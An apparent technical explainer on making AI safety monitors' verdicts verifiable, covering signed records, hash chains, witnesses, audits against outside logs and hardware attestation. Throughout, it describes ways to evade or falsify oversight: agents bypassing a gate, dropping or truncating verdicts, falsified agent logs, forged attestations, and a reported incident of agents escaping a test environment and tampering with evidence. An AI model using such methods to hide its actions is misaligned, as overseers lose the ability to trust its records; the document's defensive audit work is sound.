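Chepuri and Srivastava tested this with two language models planning for a simulated robot. They used untrusted text, such as a printed notice, to try to change the mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109. The result shows that ordinary code applies the same rule whichever model is planning. However, the test was easy, because each attack changed something that the signed mission specified. The controlled test also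 included only seven legitimate actions. The gate allowed all seven, but that is too few to estimate how often it would obstruct real work.

One early unauthorised action got through the gate, which correctly enforced an incomplete rule. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission's author had left that condition out.

All of the agent's outgoing traffic also has to pass through the gate. Errico notes that a gate between an agent and its tools covers only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can make its own web requests can bypass it. A simple remedy is for the company to give the gate the only login for the outgoing mail server and block the agent's other internet connections.

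### When no valid verdict arrives

If the monitor is down or the record arrives damaged, a gate that *fails closed* does not send the file. A gate that *fails open* sends it anyway, so an attacker who cannot forge an "allow" can still get the file sent by cutting the connection.

Errico's specification forbids any mode that bypasses the policy check, but elsewhere it only recommends against failing open when developers build the check into an agent's own software. Implementers should follow the stricter rule.

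If the gate fails closed, the company can send no files while the monitor is down, which is nearly nine hours a year for a monitor that works 99.9 percent of the time. Anyone who can overload the monitor can also stop the company's work, an attack that Errico's specification does not cover. During an outage, staff with an urgent file may look for a way around the gate.

Stopping is sometimes dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping the robot, releasing a dangerous force or calling for help, under a separate, narrow policy. For the company, a named manager could sign an approval for one file and one recipient, and the gate could check that approval as strictly as it checks a monitor's verdict.

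A coding mistake can make a gate fail open. One verification function in the OpenSSL library returns 1 for a good signature, 0 for a bad one and −1 for an error. In January 2009 OpenSSL's developers disclosed that parts of their own code had treated −1 as success, so a malformed signature could pass as a good one.

AIREP keeps errors of this kind separate from bad signatures. Abak defines three outcomes for grading a record, and a gate could use them like this:

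| Outcome | Meaning in AIREP | Example at the gate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The check ran and the record did not pass | The signature does not match | Stop the file and investigate tampering |
| Withheld | The check could not run, because the verifier's own inputs were missing or malformed | The list of revoked keys will not load | Stop the file, repair the fault and ask for a new verdict |
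| Caveat | The record passed, with a warning | The algorithm label differs from the one on file | Continue, and have someone look into it |

A result of "failure" or "withheld" stops the file, but different people need to handle each. If the gate reported both as "invalid", the security team would soon learn to ignore the alarm. AIREP never treats a check as passed if it could not run.

### Several monitors

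A gate can ask several monitors and act on a *quorum*, a minimum number of "allow" verdicts. Suppose each of three monitors misses 10 percent of leaks, wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless files, and is down 0.1 percent of the time. If their mistakes and outages are unrelated, the results are:

| Rule for sending a file | Leaks sent | Harmless files held | Time a year without enough monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
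| One monitor, which must allow | 10% | 2% | 8.8 hours |
| All three must allow | 0.1% | 5.9% | 26 hours |
| Two of three must allow | 2.8% | 0.12% | 95 seconds |
| Any one of three must allow | 27% | 0.0008% | Under a second |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree improves on a single monitor in every column, but much of the improvement depends on the assumption that their mistakes are unrelated. Three monitors built on the same language model probably miss many of the same leaks, and if they miss exactly the same ones, the three are no better than one.

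The gate should count "allow" verdicts rather than treat the absence of a "block" as approval. If it sends the file whenever no "block" arrives, an attacker on the network can get the file sent by dropping the "block" verdict. The gate also needs a list of the expected monitors, so that one monitor's verdict sent three times counts once. Each verdict must carry the same action digest.

When the monitors disagree, the gate can hold the file for a person to decide. Errico includes this as a separate outcome, "defer", for cases where the available information supports neither answer. The system has to keep track of deferred actions and their order so that none are lost.

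The number of approvals required can also depend on the risk. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, ordinary robot movements need one approval, riskier ones need two, and the most dangerous need a larger number set in advance. Each high-risk approval has an expiry time and a counter and covers one mission and one action, so a supervisor's approval for the robot to enter one restricted room does not let it enter others.

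A company can run three monitors, give each its own key, and still control every verdict. Such verdicts fail Farley's test for independent evidence, which requires the reader to have separate grounds for believing that someone other than the receipt's signer controls each key. The partner's auditor should therefore count the company's three monitors as one source, even though the gate may sensibly treat them as three.

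Two outside firms that each run a monitor on the same underlying model would pass the test for independent control, but their monitors could still miss the same leak. The auditor should therefore ask which model each firm uses.

In a quorum, each monitor should sign a full verdict record that includes the action digest and the nonce, because an evidence entry in Farley's format does not have to identify the decision.

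### From decision to effect

After the gate accepts an "allow", the file may still not reach the partner, because the mail server may never get the instruction or may get it and fail. Farley warns that readers wrongly conclude that an action happened because a receipt permitted it, or that the gate stopped an action because no receipt shows that the action ran.

Abak gives each stage its own kind of record:

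| Record | Who reports | Possible content | For the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The monitor | Release, block, defer, redact, escalate to a person, or kill | The monitor released the file |
| Control | The sender or the receiver of the instruction | Dispatched, received, or delivery failed | The gate told the mail server to send it |
| Execution | The program that acts | Executed, failed, or suppressed | The mail server passed it to the partner's server |
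| Effect | Whoever observes the result | The state observed afterwards | The partner's server holds a file with the same digest |

AIREP treats the dispatch of an instruction and its receipt as separate facts, because the gate's report that it dispatched the instruction does not show that the mail server received it. An effect record must also state whether the observer is the program that acted, an independent party or unknown. A mail server's confirmation of its own delivery is not independent, even if it has a separate record.

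Suppose the mail server acknowledges the instruction and then crashes. The auditor has a decision and a control record but no execution record. Abak's software for comparing the records reports the execution as "missing", which does not mean that the file wasn't sent. If the gate sends the instruction again, the file could be delivered twice. AIREP gives each instruction an identifier, and a mail server that remembers those identifiers could refuse a repeat.

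The comparison software gives an overall result of "failure" if any check fails, "incomplete" if any record is missing or any question is undecided, and "satisfied" otherwise. Abak tested the separation of stages by mapping AIREP onto Hermes, an open-source agent, using eleven invented scenarios. They include an approval whose instruction was never sent and an action that differed from the one approved. He wrote both the mapping and the scenarios, so the exercise shows that the format can express these cases but not how often real systems would record them correctly.

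### Governable AI and its proof

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a gate for AI systems that control dangerous machinery, such as cars, and offer a proof that even an AI of unlimited intelligence could not get past it. The AI runs on a separate computer and can send commands only to a *rule enforcement module*, a program that applies fixed rules to each command. The module passes the command on, replaces it with a safe one (for example, by limiting the steering angle), or does nothing.

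A signature module protects the rules and the program. The people responsible for the rules sign them on an offline computer, using a key that never leaves a USB device. The design can require several people to sign. The enforcement module checks the signature and version number before it loads new rules, and a security chip allows only signed code to start.

The design does not sign individual commands or the module's decisions about them. It does not need to do so to protect the car, because the device that judges a command also passes it to the brakes, and no verdict crosses a network where someone could change it. However, an auditor would have no signed record of any particular decision.

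The proof makes three assumptions about the situation:

- The AI and the machinery run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- People can write rules under which every command, once the module has applied them, is acceptable in every state of the machine.

It makes three more about cryptography:

- Each public key has exactly one matching private key.
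- Verifying a signature undoes the signing and returns the value that the signer signed.
- Two different inputs never have the same digest.

From the cryptographic assumptions, Wang and colleagues derive that

Verify(Sign(H(*x*), sk), pk) = H(*y*) exactly when *x* = *y* and the keys sk and pk match.

If the check passes, the running enforcement module is the one its developers signed, and the rules it has loaded are the ones the rule-makers signed. Under the assumption about rules, every command the module sends is then acceptable.

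The paper's cryptographic assumptions are too strong for real schemes to satisfy. A hash function has far more possible inputs than outputs, so some inputs must share a digest, and we can justifiably believe only that nobody can feasibly find them. Verification in Ed25519 and ECDSA accepts or rejects and does not return the signed value, although the paper lists both as suitable. Using the ordinary definitions of unforgeability and collision resistance would probably repair the argument, but the result would then hold only against attackers with limited computing power, and only until someone finds a better attack. Wang and colleagues say that even an infinitely intelligent AI could do no better than try every key, but nobody has proved this for any practical signature scheme.

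The proof depends mostly on the assumption about rules. A file gate can satisfy it by never sending anything, though the gate would then be useless. A car at speed has no such option, because doing nothing may be dangerous. The rules must also be deterministic. "Send files only to addresses on this list" meets that requirement, but "block files that contain the partner's secrets" does not, because it needs a judgement like the monitor's score of 0.03. The proof does not cover whether that score is right. Wang and colleagues leave the quality of the rules out of scope and note that people can update the rules.

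The main experiment had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plan routes across grid maps with some squares off limits. On its own, the model succeeded on 90 percent of attempts on 3×3 maps, 70 percent on 5×5 and 10 percent on 7×7. When the module rejected illegal moves and prompted for new ones, the model succeeded every time. The rules for a small grid are easy to write completely, so the experiment could not test the assumption about rules.

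The security chip checks code when it loads, so it would not detect an attacker who later exploits a bug in the operating system. Wang and colleagues analyse nine routes of attack, none of which involves an AI persuading the key holders to sign a bad rule.

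## Detecting deleted, reordered or withheld verdicts

A signature covers only one record, so if the company deletes the signed "block" on the second file, every signature left in the archive still verifies. To find out whether the agent ever tried to send something it shouldn't have, an auditor needs evidence that she is looking at all the verdicts, and part of that evidence has to come from outside the company.

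### A chain of five verdicts

In a *hash chain*, each record contains the digest of the record before it. Suppose the monitoring service signs five verdicts in a row, V₁ to V₅. Before it signs each one, it adds a field called `previous`, which holds SHA-256 of the whole preceding record, including its signature. The first record has zeros there. With invented digests cut to four characters, the chain is:

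| Record | Verdict | `previous` | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | allow | 0000 | 5a1c |
| V₂ | allow | 5a1c | e07b |
| V₃ | allow | e07b | 93d4 |
| V₄ | block | 93d4 | 1f68 |
| V₅ | allow | 1f68 | c2ae |

The auditor hashes each record and compares the result with the next record's `previous`. Her result depends on what someone has done to the archive:

| Change | Signatures | Links |
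|---|---|---|
| Edit V₂ without the signing key | V₂ fails | V₃ does not match V₂ |
| Edit V₂ and sign it again with the key | All pass | V₃ does not match V₂ |
| Remove V₃ | All pass | V₄ does not match V₂ |
| Swap V₂ and V₃ | All pass | Three links fail |
| Cut off V₄ and V₅ | All pass | All match |
| Edit V₂, then rebuild and sign V₂ to V₅ again | All pass | All match |

The auditor can tell that V₃ is gone because V₄ contains 93d4 and no remaining record has that digest. But only V₅ refers to V₄, and nothing refers to V₅, so someone can delete both without breaking a link. This is called *truncation*, and it doesn't require the signing key. Farley considers it the omission most worth guarding against, because the receipt an operator would like to hide is usually the most recent one.

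According to the abstract of IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), a draft format for signed records of what agents do, a verifier who has only the records and the public key can detect the deletion of any earlier receipt. This claim is too strong for a plain hash chain, because the verifier would also need to know how long the chain should be.

The chain also has to include every verdict. In Farley's format, neither the first receipt in a chain nor a receipt outside any chain has a link, so a reader can't tell them apart. Someone with the key could sign an "allow" that belongs to no chain. A gate that requires chained verdicts should reject any record without a link unless the record starts a new chain that the gate expects.

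Records can also disappear by accident when several programs write to one log at the same time without coordination. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that two such writers silently lost 9.66 percent of the records, and eight lost 31.32 percent. A company with twenty monitoring servers should therefore give each server its own chain with a single writer. The auditor then needs a list of the chains, because deleting a whole chain breaks no links in the others.

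### Signed checkpoints

To detect truncation, the auditor needs to know how far the chain had reached at some point in time. A *checkpoint* is a signed statement of exactly that:

```json
{
  "chain_id": "leak-monitor-03",
  "head_sequence": 5,
  "head_digest": "sha256:c2ae...",
  "chain_length": 5,
  "witnessed_at": "2026-10-05T10:00:00Z"
}
```

If the company shows the auditor only V₁ to V₃, she can see that two records are missing. If the company has rewritten the chain from V₂ onwards, the last record no longer has the digest c2ae.

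A checkpoint stored next to the records does not protect against anyone who can delete both. The verifier in *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, accepts a digest and an entry count kept elsewhere, but the released version does not include an outside party to keep them. An administrator who controls both the log and the verifier can therefore still shorten or rewrite the log. For the file-sending company, the simplest outside holder is the suspicious partner, which could receive a checkpoint by email every minute.

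Verdicts signed since the last checkpoint can still go missing undetected. This risk lasts until the next checkpoint, and *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) shortens the interval between checkpoints to one pass through an agent's loop. With a checkpoint every minute, a monitor that signs 1,000 verdicts a second could lose up to 60,000 this way. A monitor that signs few verdicts might lose only one, but that one could be an important "block". The signer should therefore send an extra checkpoint immediately after each "block".

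AIREP has a separate assurance level for this, called Witnessed, above the level that requires a valid signature from an accepted key. A record reaches it only if an independent witness has signed a checkpoint with the five fields shown above and the checkpoint is recent enough for the verifier's policy. The verifier takes the time from inside the signed statement, because anyone could change an unsigned time stored beside it. Abak limits the claim to what the witness saw, so the level shows that nobody has shortened the chain below that checkpoint, but not that the chain contains everything that happened.

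A witness that signs every checkpoint it receives does little more than record when each one arrived. The company could send it a checkpoint at ten o'clock, rewrite the chain, and send a checkpoint for the new version at eleven. To catch this, the witness has to check that the new chain begins with the old one. With a hash chain, that means obtaining every record added in between. With a Merkle tree, the check takes much less data and computation.

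### Consistency proofs

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, say that an untrusted log operator must be able to prove that any given event is still in the log and that the current log agrees with past versions of it. An inclusion proof, described earlier, meets the first requirement, and a *consistency proof* meets the second.

Suppose the witness signed the root of a tree with six records, and the log now has eight. N₁₄ stands for the combined digest of records 1 to 4, and N₅₆, N₇₈ and N₅₈ stand for the other groups. The company sends three digests, N₁₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈. The witness then does the following:

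1. It combines N₁₄ with N₅₆ and checks that the result is the old root.
2. It combines N₅₆ with N₇₈ to get N₅₈.
3. It combines N₁₄ with N₅₈ and checks that the result is the new root.

Both roots are built from the same N₁₄ and N₅₆, so the first six records must be the same in both trees. To change or remove one of them without changing N₁₄ or N₅₆, a company would have to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

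The witness never sees the records, which helps if they are confidential. The proof is also small. Zhang cites Crosby and Wallach's figure of 3 KB for a log of 80 million events, and Crosby and Wallach estimate about 800 MB for a hash chain of the same length. Their 2009 prototype recorded more than 1,750 events a second and answered more than 8,000 audit requests a second, so it could have kept up with a monitor that signs 1,000 verdicts a second.

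Crosby and Wallach guarantee protection only for events that the log accepted before its operator became dishonest, and they assume that the programs sending events are honest.

### Split views

A company could keep two logs, showing a regulator the one that contains the "block" and the partner's auditor the one that omits it. Each log has valid signatures, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so neither reader notices the discrepancy as long as the company maintains both. Cryptographers call this *equivocation* or a *split view*. Neither Farley's format nor Zhang's program detects it.

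Readers can detect a split view by comparing the signed roots they received, a practice called *gossip*. If the auditor and the regulator hold different signed roots for the same number of records, the company has signed two versions of its history. Those two signed roots are enough to prove the deception to anyone else.

Gossip works only if readers know about one another. The alternative is to have several witnesses countersign each root. A witness remembers the last root it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof, and readers reject any root with too few witness signatures. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, readers require *t* signatures, and *f* of the witnesses are dishonest and will sign anything. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, so the company can collect at most *n* + *f* signatures across both. It needs 2*t*. A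 split view is therefore impossible if

2*t* > *n* + *f*.

With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, a single dishonest witness can break the protection. If readers require four signatures, the protection holds with up to two dishonest witnesses, but nobody can accept a new root while two witnesses are offline.

### Logs already in operation

The largest logs of this kind record website certificates. A certificate authority that issued a false certificate for a bank could help someone impersonate the bank, so major browsers refuse most certificates without proof of logging, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The current specification is Certificate Transparency 2.0 (RFC 9162, 2021), but working logs have largely kept to the 2013 version, RFC 6962, whose tree structure Farley and Zhang both use.

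SCITT generalises the idea to signed statements of any kind. The IETF has published its architecture as RFC 9943, which compares registration in a log to notarisation. An issuer signs a statement and submits it to a *transparency service*, which checks it against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns signed proof of inclusion. In SCITT, "receipt" means this proof, whereas Farley and others use the word for the signed verdict itself. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027, adapts the architecture to hash-chained records of what an agent did and which verdict it received.

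Sigstore already runs a public log, Rekor, and Farley reports a working proof of concept that submits receipts to it in DSSE envelopes. A monitoring company should probably submit only its checkpoints, because a public entry for each verdict would show outsiders how many proposals its agents make and when.

The company can also publish its checkpoints on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, group an agent's events into batches and combine each batch's Merkle root, *M*, with the previous result:

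*R*ₜ = SHA-256(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Only the 32 bytes of *R*ₜ and a pointer to the previous value go on the blockchain, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. Publishing 1,000 of these values, one for every hundred events, cost $2.30, so publishing one every minute would cost about $3.30 a day. Everyone reads the same blockchain, so a split view is difficult if the company has announced in advance which account it publishes from. If two values from that account have the same batch number, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. In tests on synthetic logs, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork, with no false alarms.

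Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend this mainly for parties who have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. It is simpler for the file-sending company and its partner to name a log or a time-stamping authority in their contract.

### Files that never got a verdict

These methods protect only records that reached the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, accepts that publishing digests cannot recover an event that nobody captured. Brömme was responding to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Independent investigators documented the agents' attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in the transcripts of their own actions.

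Zhao extends the earlier proof about unlogged emails to chains and checkpoints. Suppose the company claims that its monitor judged every file the agent sent in October, and an outside witness holds the checkpoint for five verdicts. If the agent also sent a sixth file by a route that avoided the monitor, the signed records, the links between them and the checkpoint would be exactly the same, so they cannot support the claim. More witnesses or a stronger signature scheme would not change this, because they would apply to the same five records.

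The support must come from a record the company does not control. Zhao's proofs also give only necessary conditions. An outside record of email is not enough if the agent can also upload files to a website.

Disproving the claim that every outgoing file received a verdict takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the mail server's log shows that a file left and a complete verdict log contains no verdict for it, the claim is false, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor has to account for every file.

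Financial auditors test *occurrence*, whether the recorded events happened, separately from *completeness*, whether the books include every event. To test completeness, they start from outside documents and trace them into the books. A signature and a chain provide some evidence that the recorded verdicts occurred, but almost none that the record includes every verdict.

### The 28-run experiment

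Zhao cites the experiment in which Dai and colleagues made the coding agent aider falsify its own log. The hash chain flagged none of the 14 omissions and 14 fabrications, but a ledger that the researchers kept outside aider's software exposed all 28.

A separate process kept a ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. The ledger had its own hash chain, and a public service timestamped its latest entry. A simple program then compared the ledger with the agent's log. Entries found only in the ledger were omissions, and entries found only in the agent's log were fabrications or alterations.

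The researchers knew in advance that all 28 runs contained a falsehood, so the result shows that the method can work but not how often it raises false alarms. To measure that, they ran the comparison on 115 altered records in five formats and on the unaltered originals. It found 109 of the alterations. But it also flagged 37 of the originals when it used only the exceptions the researchers had listed beforehand for text that an agent's software legitimately adds. Extending the list cut the false alarms to one, but the researchers had read the records by then. The later test described above, which raised no false alarms on 84 records, is better evidence because they had fixed every rule before the runs began.

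Careful reading was not an adequate substitute for the second ledger. One language model identified 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, identified 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, though the records looked complete and in order. For example, when the model asked for several tools at once, the software refused the request and saved neither the request nor the refusal. A monitor that judged requests at that point could accidentally lose some from its archive in the same way.

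Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. They therefore checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched byte for byte. The business partner would not accept the same assumption about the company. If the company's monitor is a language model rented from an outside provider, that provider may hold similar copies. The auditor could ask the provider how many times the monitor ran in October and compare the answer with the number of verdicts in the archive.

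### Numbering the proposals

A gap in the numbering reveals a missing record only if the record was numbered before it disappeared. The signer's `sequence` field can't reveal a verdict that was never signed, because the signer numbers only the verdicts it signs. If the monitor crashes while judging a file, the next verdict gets the next number, leaving no gap.

The gate should number each proposal when the agent makes it, and the monitor should copy that number into the verdict record. If the archive contains verdicts for proposals 840 and 842, the auditor can ask about 841. The gate also has to sign a short record for each proposal that never got a verdict, such as "841: monitor did not answer", because otherwise ordinary crashes would leave so many gaps that nobody would investigate them.

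*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents in multi-agent systems, puts a recorder at each of five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task handoffs between agents. Each recorder numbers its own entries and publishes digests of them to a transparency log. An action that passes through none of these points never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

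### Records that report nothing

Numbering the verdicts does not reveal that the last records are missing, or that the monitor was switched off for an afternoon. To make these gaps detectable, the signer can send a regular record, often called a *heartbeat*, even when there is nothing to report. It would contain the time, the digest of the latest verdict and the number of verdicts since the previous heartbeat, so it can double as a checkpoint. Treaty sensors have the same advantage because they send data continuously.

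With one heartbeat a minute, the partner expects 1,440 a day. If it receives 1,432, the company has to account for the eight missing minutes. The partner should record when each heartbeat arrives, because the company could otherwise sign the missing eight later and backdate them.

An honest company also needs a way to record a signer outage. Gomes Marques defines an `unsigned_gap` entry for this in his stricter version of Farley's format. The entry records why signatures are missing but cannot show what the agent did in the meantime. If the gate stops every file while the signer is down, no files should go out, and the mail server's log can confirm this.

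### Matching verdicts with deliveries

The last step is to compare the verdicts with a record that the company does not write. If an outside firm runs the mail server, the auditor can get the list of delivered files from that firm and match each file to a verdict by file digest, recipient and time. She has to check each list against the other, because checking only the verdicts would miss any delivered file that has no verdict.

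| Verdict record | Mail server's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Delivered | The records agree |
| Allow | Nothing | The delivery failed, or the file went another way |
| Block | Nothing | The gate probably held the file |
| Block | Delivered | Someone bypassed or overrode the gate |
| None | Delivered | The monitor never judged the file, or its verdict is missing |
| None | Nothing | Either nothing happened, or both records missed it |

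A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the cause is often unclear. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message. In another example, a firm has lost an hour of its approval log in a storage migration. Zhao reaches no verdict on the email from that hour, since it may have been approved, and reports the lost log as a separate failing.

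Comparing verdicts with deliveries cannot reveal a missing "block" verdict, because a blocked file never reaches the mail server. If the agent tried forty times to send the partner's data and the monitor blocked every attempt, the company could withhold all forty verdicts without creating a discrepancy in the delivery log. To find them, the auditor needs a record, kept outside the company, of what the agent proposed. If the agent runs on a rented model, the provider's copies of the model's replies would serve, since each proposal begins as one of those replies.

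The company and its partner should also agree beforehand on what a gap means. Zhao asks whether silence should ever count as a violation. In a business contract, it is reasonable to treat a delivered file without a verdict as unmonitored, and to count a missing heartbeat against the company unless the mail server's log shows that nothing went out during that minute. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide would be better off losing a record than producing it.

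## Proving which monitor produced a verdict

The signature on the example record does not prove that "leak-monitor 2.4.1" produced it. The company could give the signing key to a cheaper monitor that misses more leaks, or to a program that always outputs 0.03, and either could copy the version name and policy digest into its records.

To show which monitor produced a verdict, the company can run the monitor on hardware that reports which program it has loaded, attach a mathematical proof that the computation was carried out correctly, or keep the monitor's inputs so that somebody else can rerun the monitor on them.

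### Remote attestation step by step

An enclave can protect a whole monitor as well as its signing key, and even the computer's administrator should be unable to read or alter what is inside. Jin and colleagues describe how a platform attests that a public program *f*, running in an enclave, turned an input *x* into an output *r*:

1. **Measurement.** The platform hashes *f* as the enclave loads it. The digest, *m*, is called the measurement.
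2. **Commitment.** The program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and passes it to the platform.
3. **Signing.** The platform signs *m* and *d* together. Its key has a chain of certificates that ends at the platform's owner, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) for its Nitro Enclaves, or Intel for its Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).
4. **Verification.** The auditor checks the signature and certificates, compares *m* with a measurement she computed from the published program, and recomputes *d* from the input and output.

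For the outgoing file, *x* would contain the file, the proposed action and the gate's nonce, and *r* would be the verdict record.

The platform signs whatever *d* the program supplies. The auditor therefore has to read the program, or rely on someone who has, to confirm that it commits only to its own input and output. If the program accepted *d* from outside, the company could get a valid attestation for any verdict it chose.

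Every new build of the monitor has a new measurement, so the auditor needs a list of approved measurements. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), the people who set an organisation's thresholds sign the expected measurement with the same key. The file-sending company's partner should hold a dated copy of the list, since the company could otherwise approve a weaker monitor retroactively.

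### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed the Proof-of-Guardrail system for people who use an AI agent that someone else runs. The developer claims that a safety monitor, or *guardrail*, checks the agent's answers, but users cannot confirm this. The developer also wants to keep the agent's instructions private.

The enclave starts with a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail, and the platform measures only this wrapper. The private agent loads afterwards as a secret input. The agent can reach a language model only through a server inside the wrapper, and that server applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs.

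Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.1 in AWS Nitro Enclaves. They used Llama Guard 3 and the fact checker Loki as guardrails and measured these average times:

| Operation | Ordinary machine (ms) | Enclave (ms) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 verdict | 421.2 | 546.7 | 30% |
| Agent's response, same test | 2,050 | 2,828 | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 | 20,408 | 28% |
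| Agent's response, same test | 1,930 | 2,408 | 25% |
| Creating an attestation | – | 97.8 | – |
| Checking an attestation | – | 5.1 | – |

They attribute the added delay to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely. The 2,828-millisecond average, for example, has a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds. Based on these averages, a gate that waited for an attested Llama Guard 3 verdict would wait about 650 milliseconds instead of 421.

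The enclave has to hold a whole operating system and all its software in memory, so it needed a larger machine at $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. A small ordinary machine that could run the agent costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month.

To simulate tampering, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the agent's response in 100. Verification failed every time. Each change alters a digest or breaks a signature, so the trials confirm that the checks work as designed but provide little evidence about subtler attacks.

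The wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through a commercial service outside the enclave, so the attestation covers the wrapper but not the model. Users have to trust the service to run the model it advertises. The same would be true if the file-sending company's monitor called a rented model.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of unsafe texts, and only 59 percent of the texts it flagged were unsafe, for an F1 score of 0.56. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail, find wording that gets past it, and attach a valid proof to the harmful answer.

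The private agent is another weak point because it may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest admitting only agents that consist of text instructions. Their chat version also leaves the user's question out of *d*, so someone could present a genuine attested answer as the reply to a different question.

### Attesting the signing key once

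A monitoring service can use one hardware attestation for many verdicts. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes an isolated test environment where regulators could check an AI agent's behaviour without seeing the model's weights. When the environment starts, it generates a signing key inside the enclave and places the public key in the hardware's attestation. The attestation took about 4 milliseconds and each later signature about 0.1 milliseconds.

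An auditor can check the attestation once and then verify ordinary signatures. A valid signature shows that the record came from an enclave that started with the approved program, provided that the program never releases the key.

KNOX also protects the judging model, which runs on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with its own attestation. Intel's attestation service likewise collects evidence from the main processor and the graphics processor separately and has both checked. KNOX's verifier compares a digest of the model's weights with the expected one. This check closes a gap in the system by Jin and colleagues, which calls Llama Guard 3 externally.

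Signing, attesting and recording added less than 1 percent to the agents' running time. This excludes the overhead of the enclave itself, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7 percent based on earlier benchmarks. Their judge blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the three agents they tested, but only 81.8 percent by the third.

The hardware measures what the enclave contains when it starts. KNOX limits the agent's system calls after that, separately for each task, and Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware attestation cannot confirm that those limits took effect. It also cannot confirm which threshold a monitor is using if the monitor loads it after starting, which is another reason to sign the threshold along with the score.

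No common format exists yet for evidence of which monitor produced a verdict. The Internet-Draft *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a signed record that ties a public key to a digest of the model's weights and a hardware attestation, but it expired on 2 October 2026.

### Attacks on enclaves

An enclave's memory is encrypted so that the machine's owner cannot read it. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on this encryption, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which all use a small device inserted between the memory and the motherboard. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) attributes the last two largely to the encryption being deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. This helps an attacker recover secrets.

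Some Intel processors use this memory to store the key that signs attestations. An attacker who extracts it can forge an attestation for a program that never ran. TEE.fail also demonstrates an attack that passes off a graphics processor's attestation from another computer as the attacker's own.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company's technology is still not meant to prevent physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to counter.

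The objection applies to the business partner's case because, if the monitor runs in the company's own server room, the party under suspicion can open the machine. Attestation is more convincing when the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre, where the company's staff cannot reach it.

The auditor then needs evidence of where the machine is. Under Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate containing the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and the verifier compares this with the identifier of the processor that produced the attestation. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Internet-Draft, describes a similar scheme from Intel. Both schemes rely on the named organisation to guard its machines. Sakurai considers better memory encryption the real remedy, but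 it requires new processors, which he does not expect soon.

Physical security does not stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports recovering the secret behind AMD's attestation keys on its EPYC Milan server processors using only software. An auditor should therefore keep a current list of the processor models she accepts. She should also ask for an outside timestamp on each attestation, because someone who extracts a platform's key can backdate attestations, just as someone who steals the monitor's key can backdate verdicts.

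### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's run

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The company might prove that "the model whose weights have this digest gives 0.03 for the file with this digest". The proving software rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of equations, and nobody can feasibly make a valid proof without values that satisfy all of them. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware maker.

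*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) applies this to disputes. A user or auditor who doubts a past result sends the input and output to the model's owner, who must prove that a model with the published weight digest produces that output from that input. An owner who cannot prove this fails the challenge. The partner's auditor could challenge the score of 0.03 in the same way.

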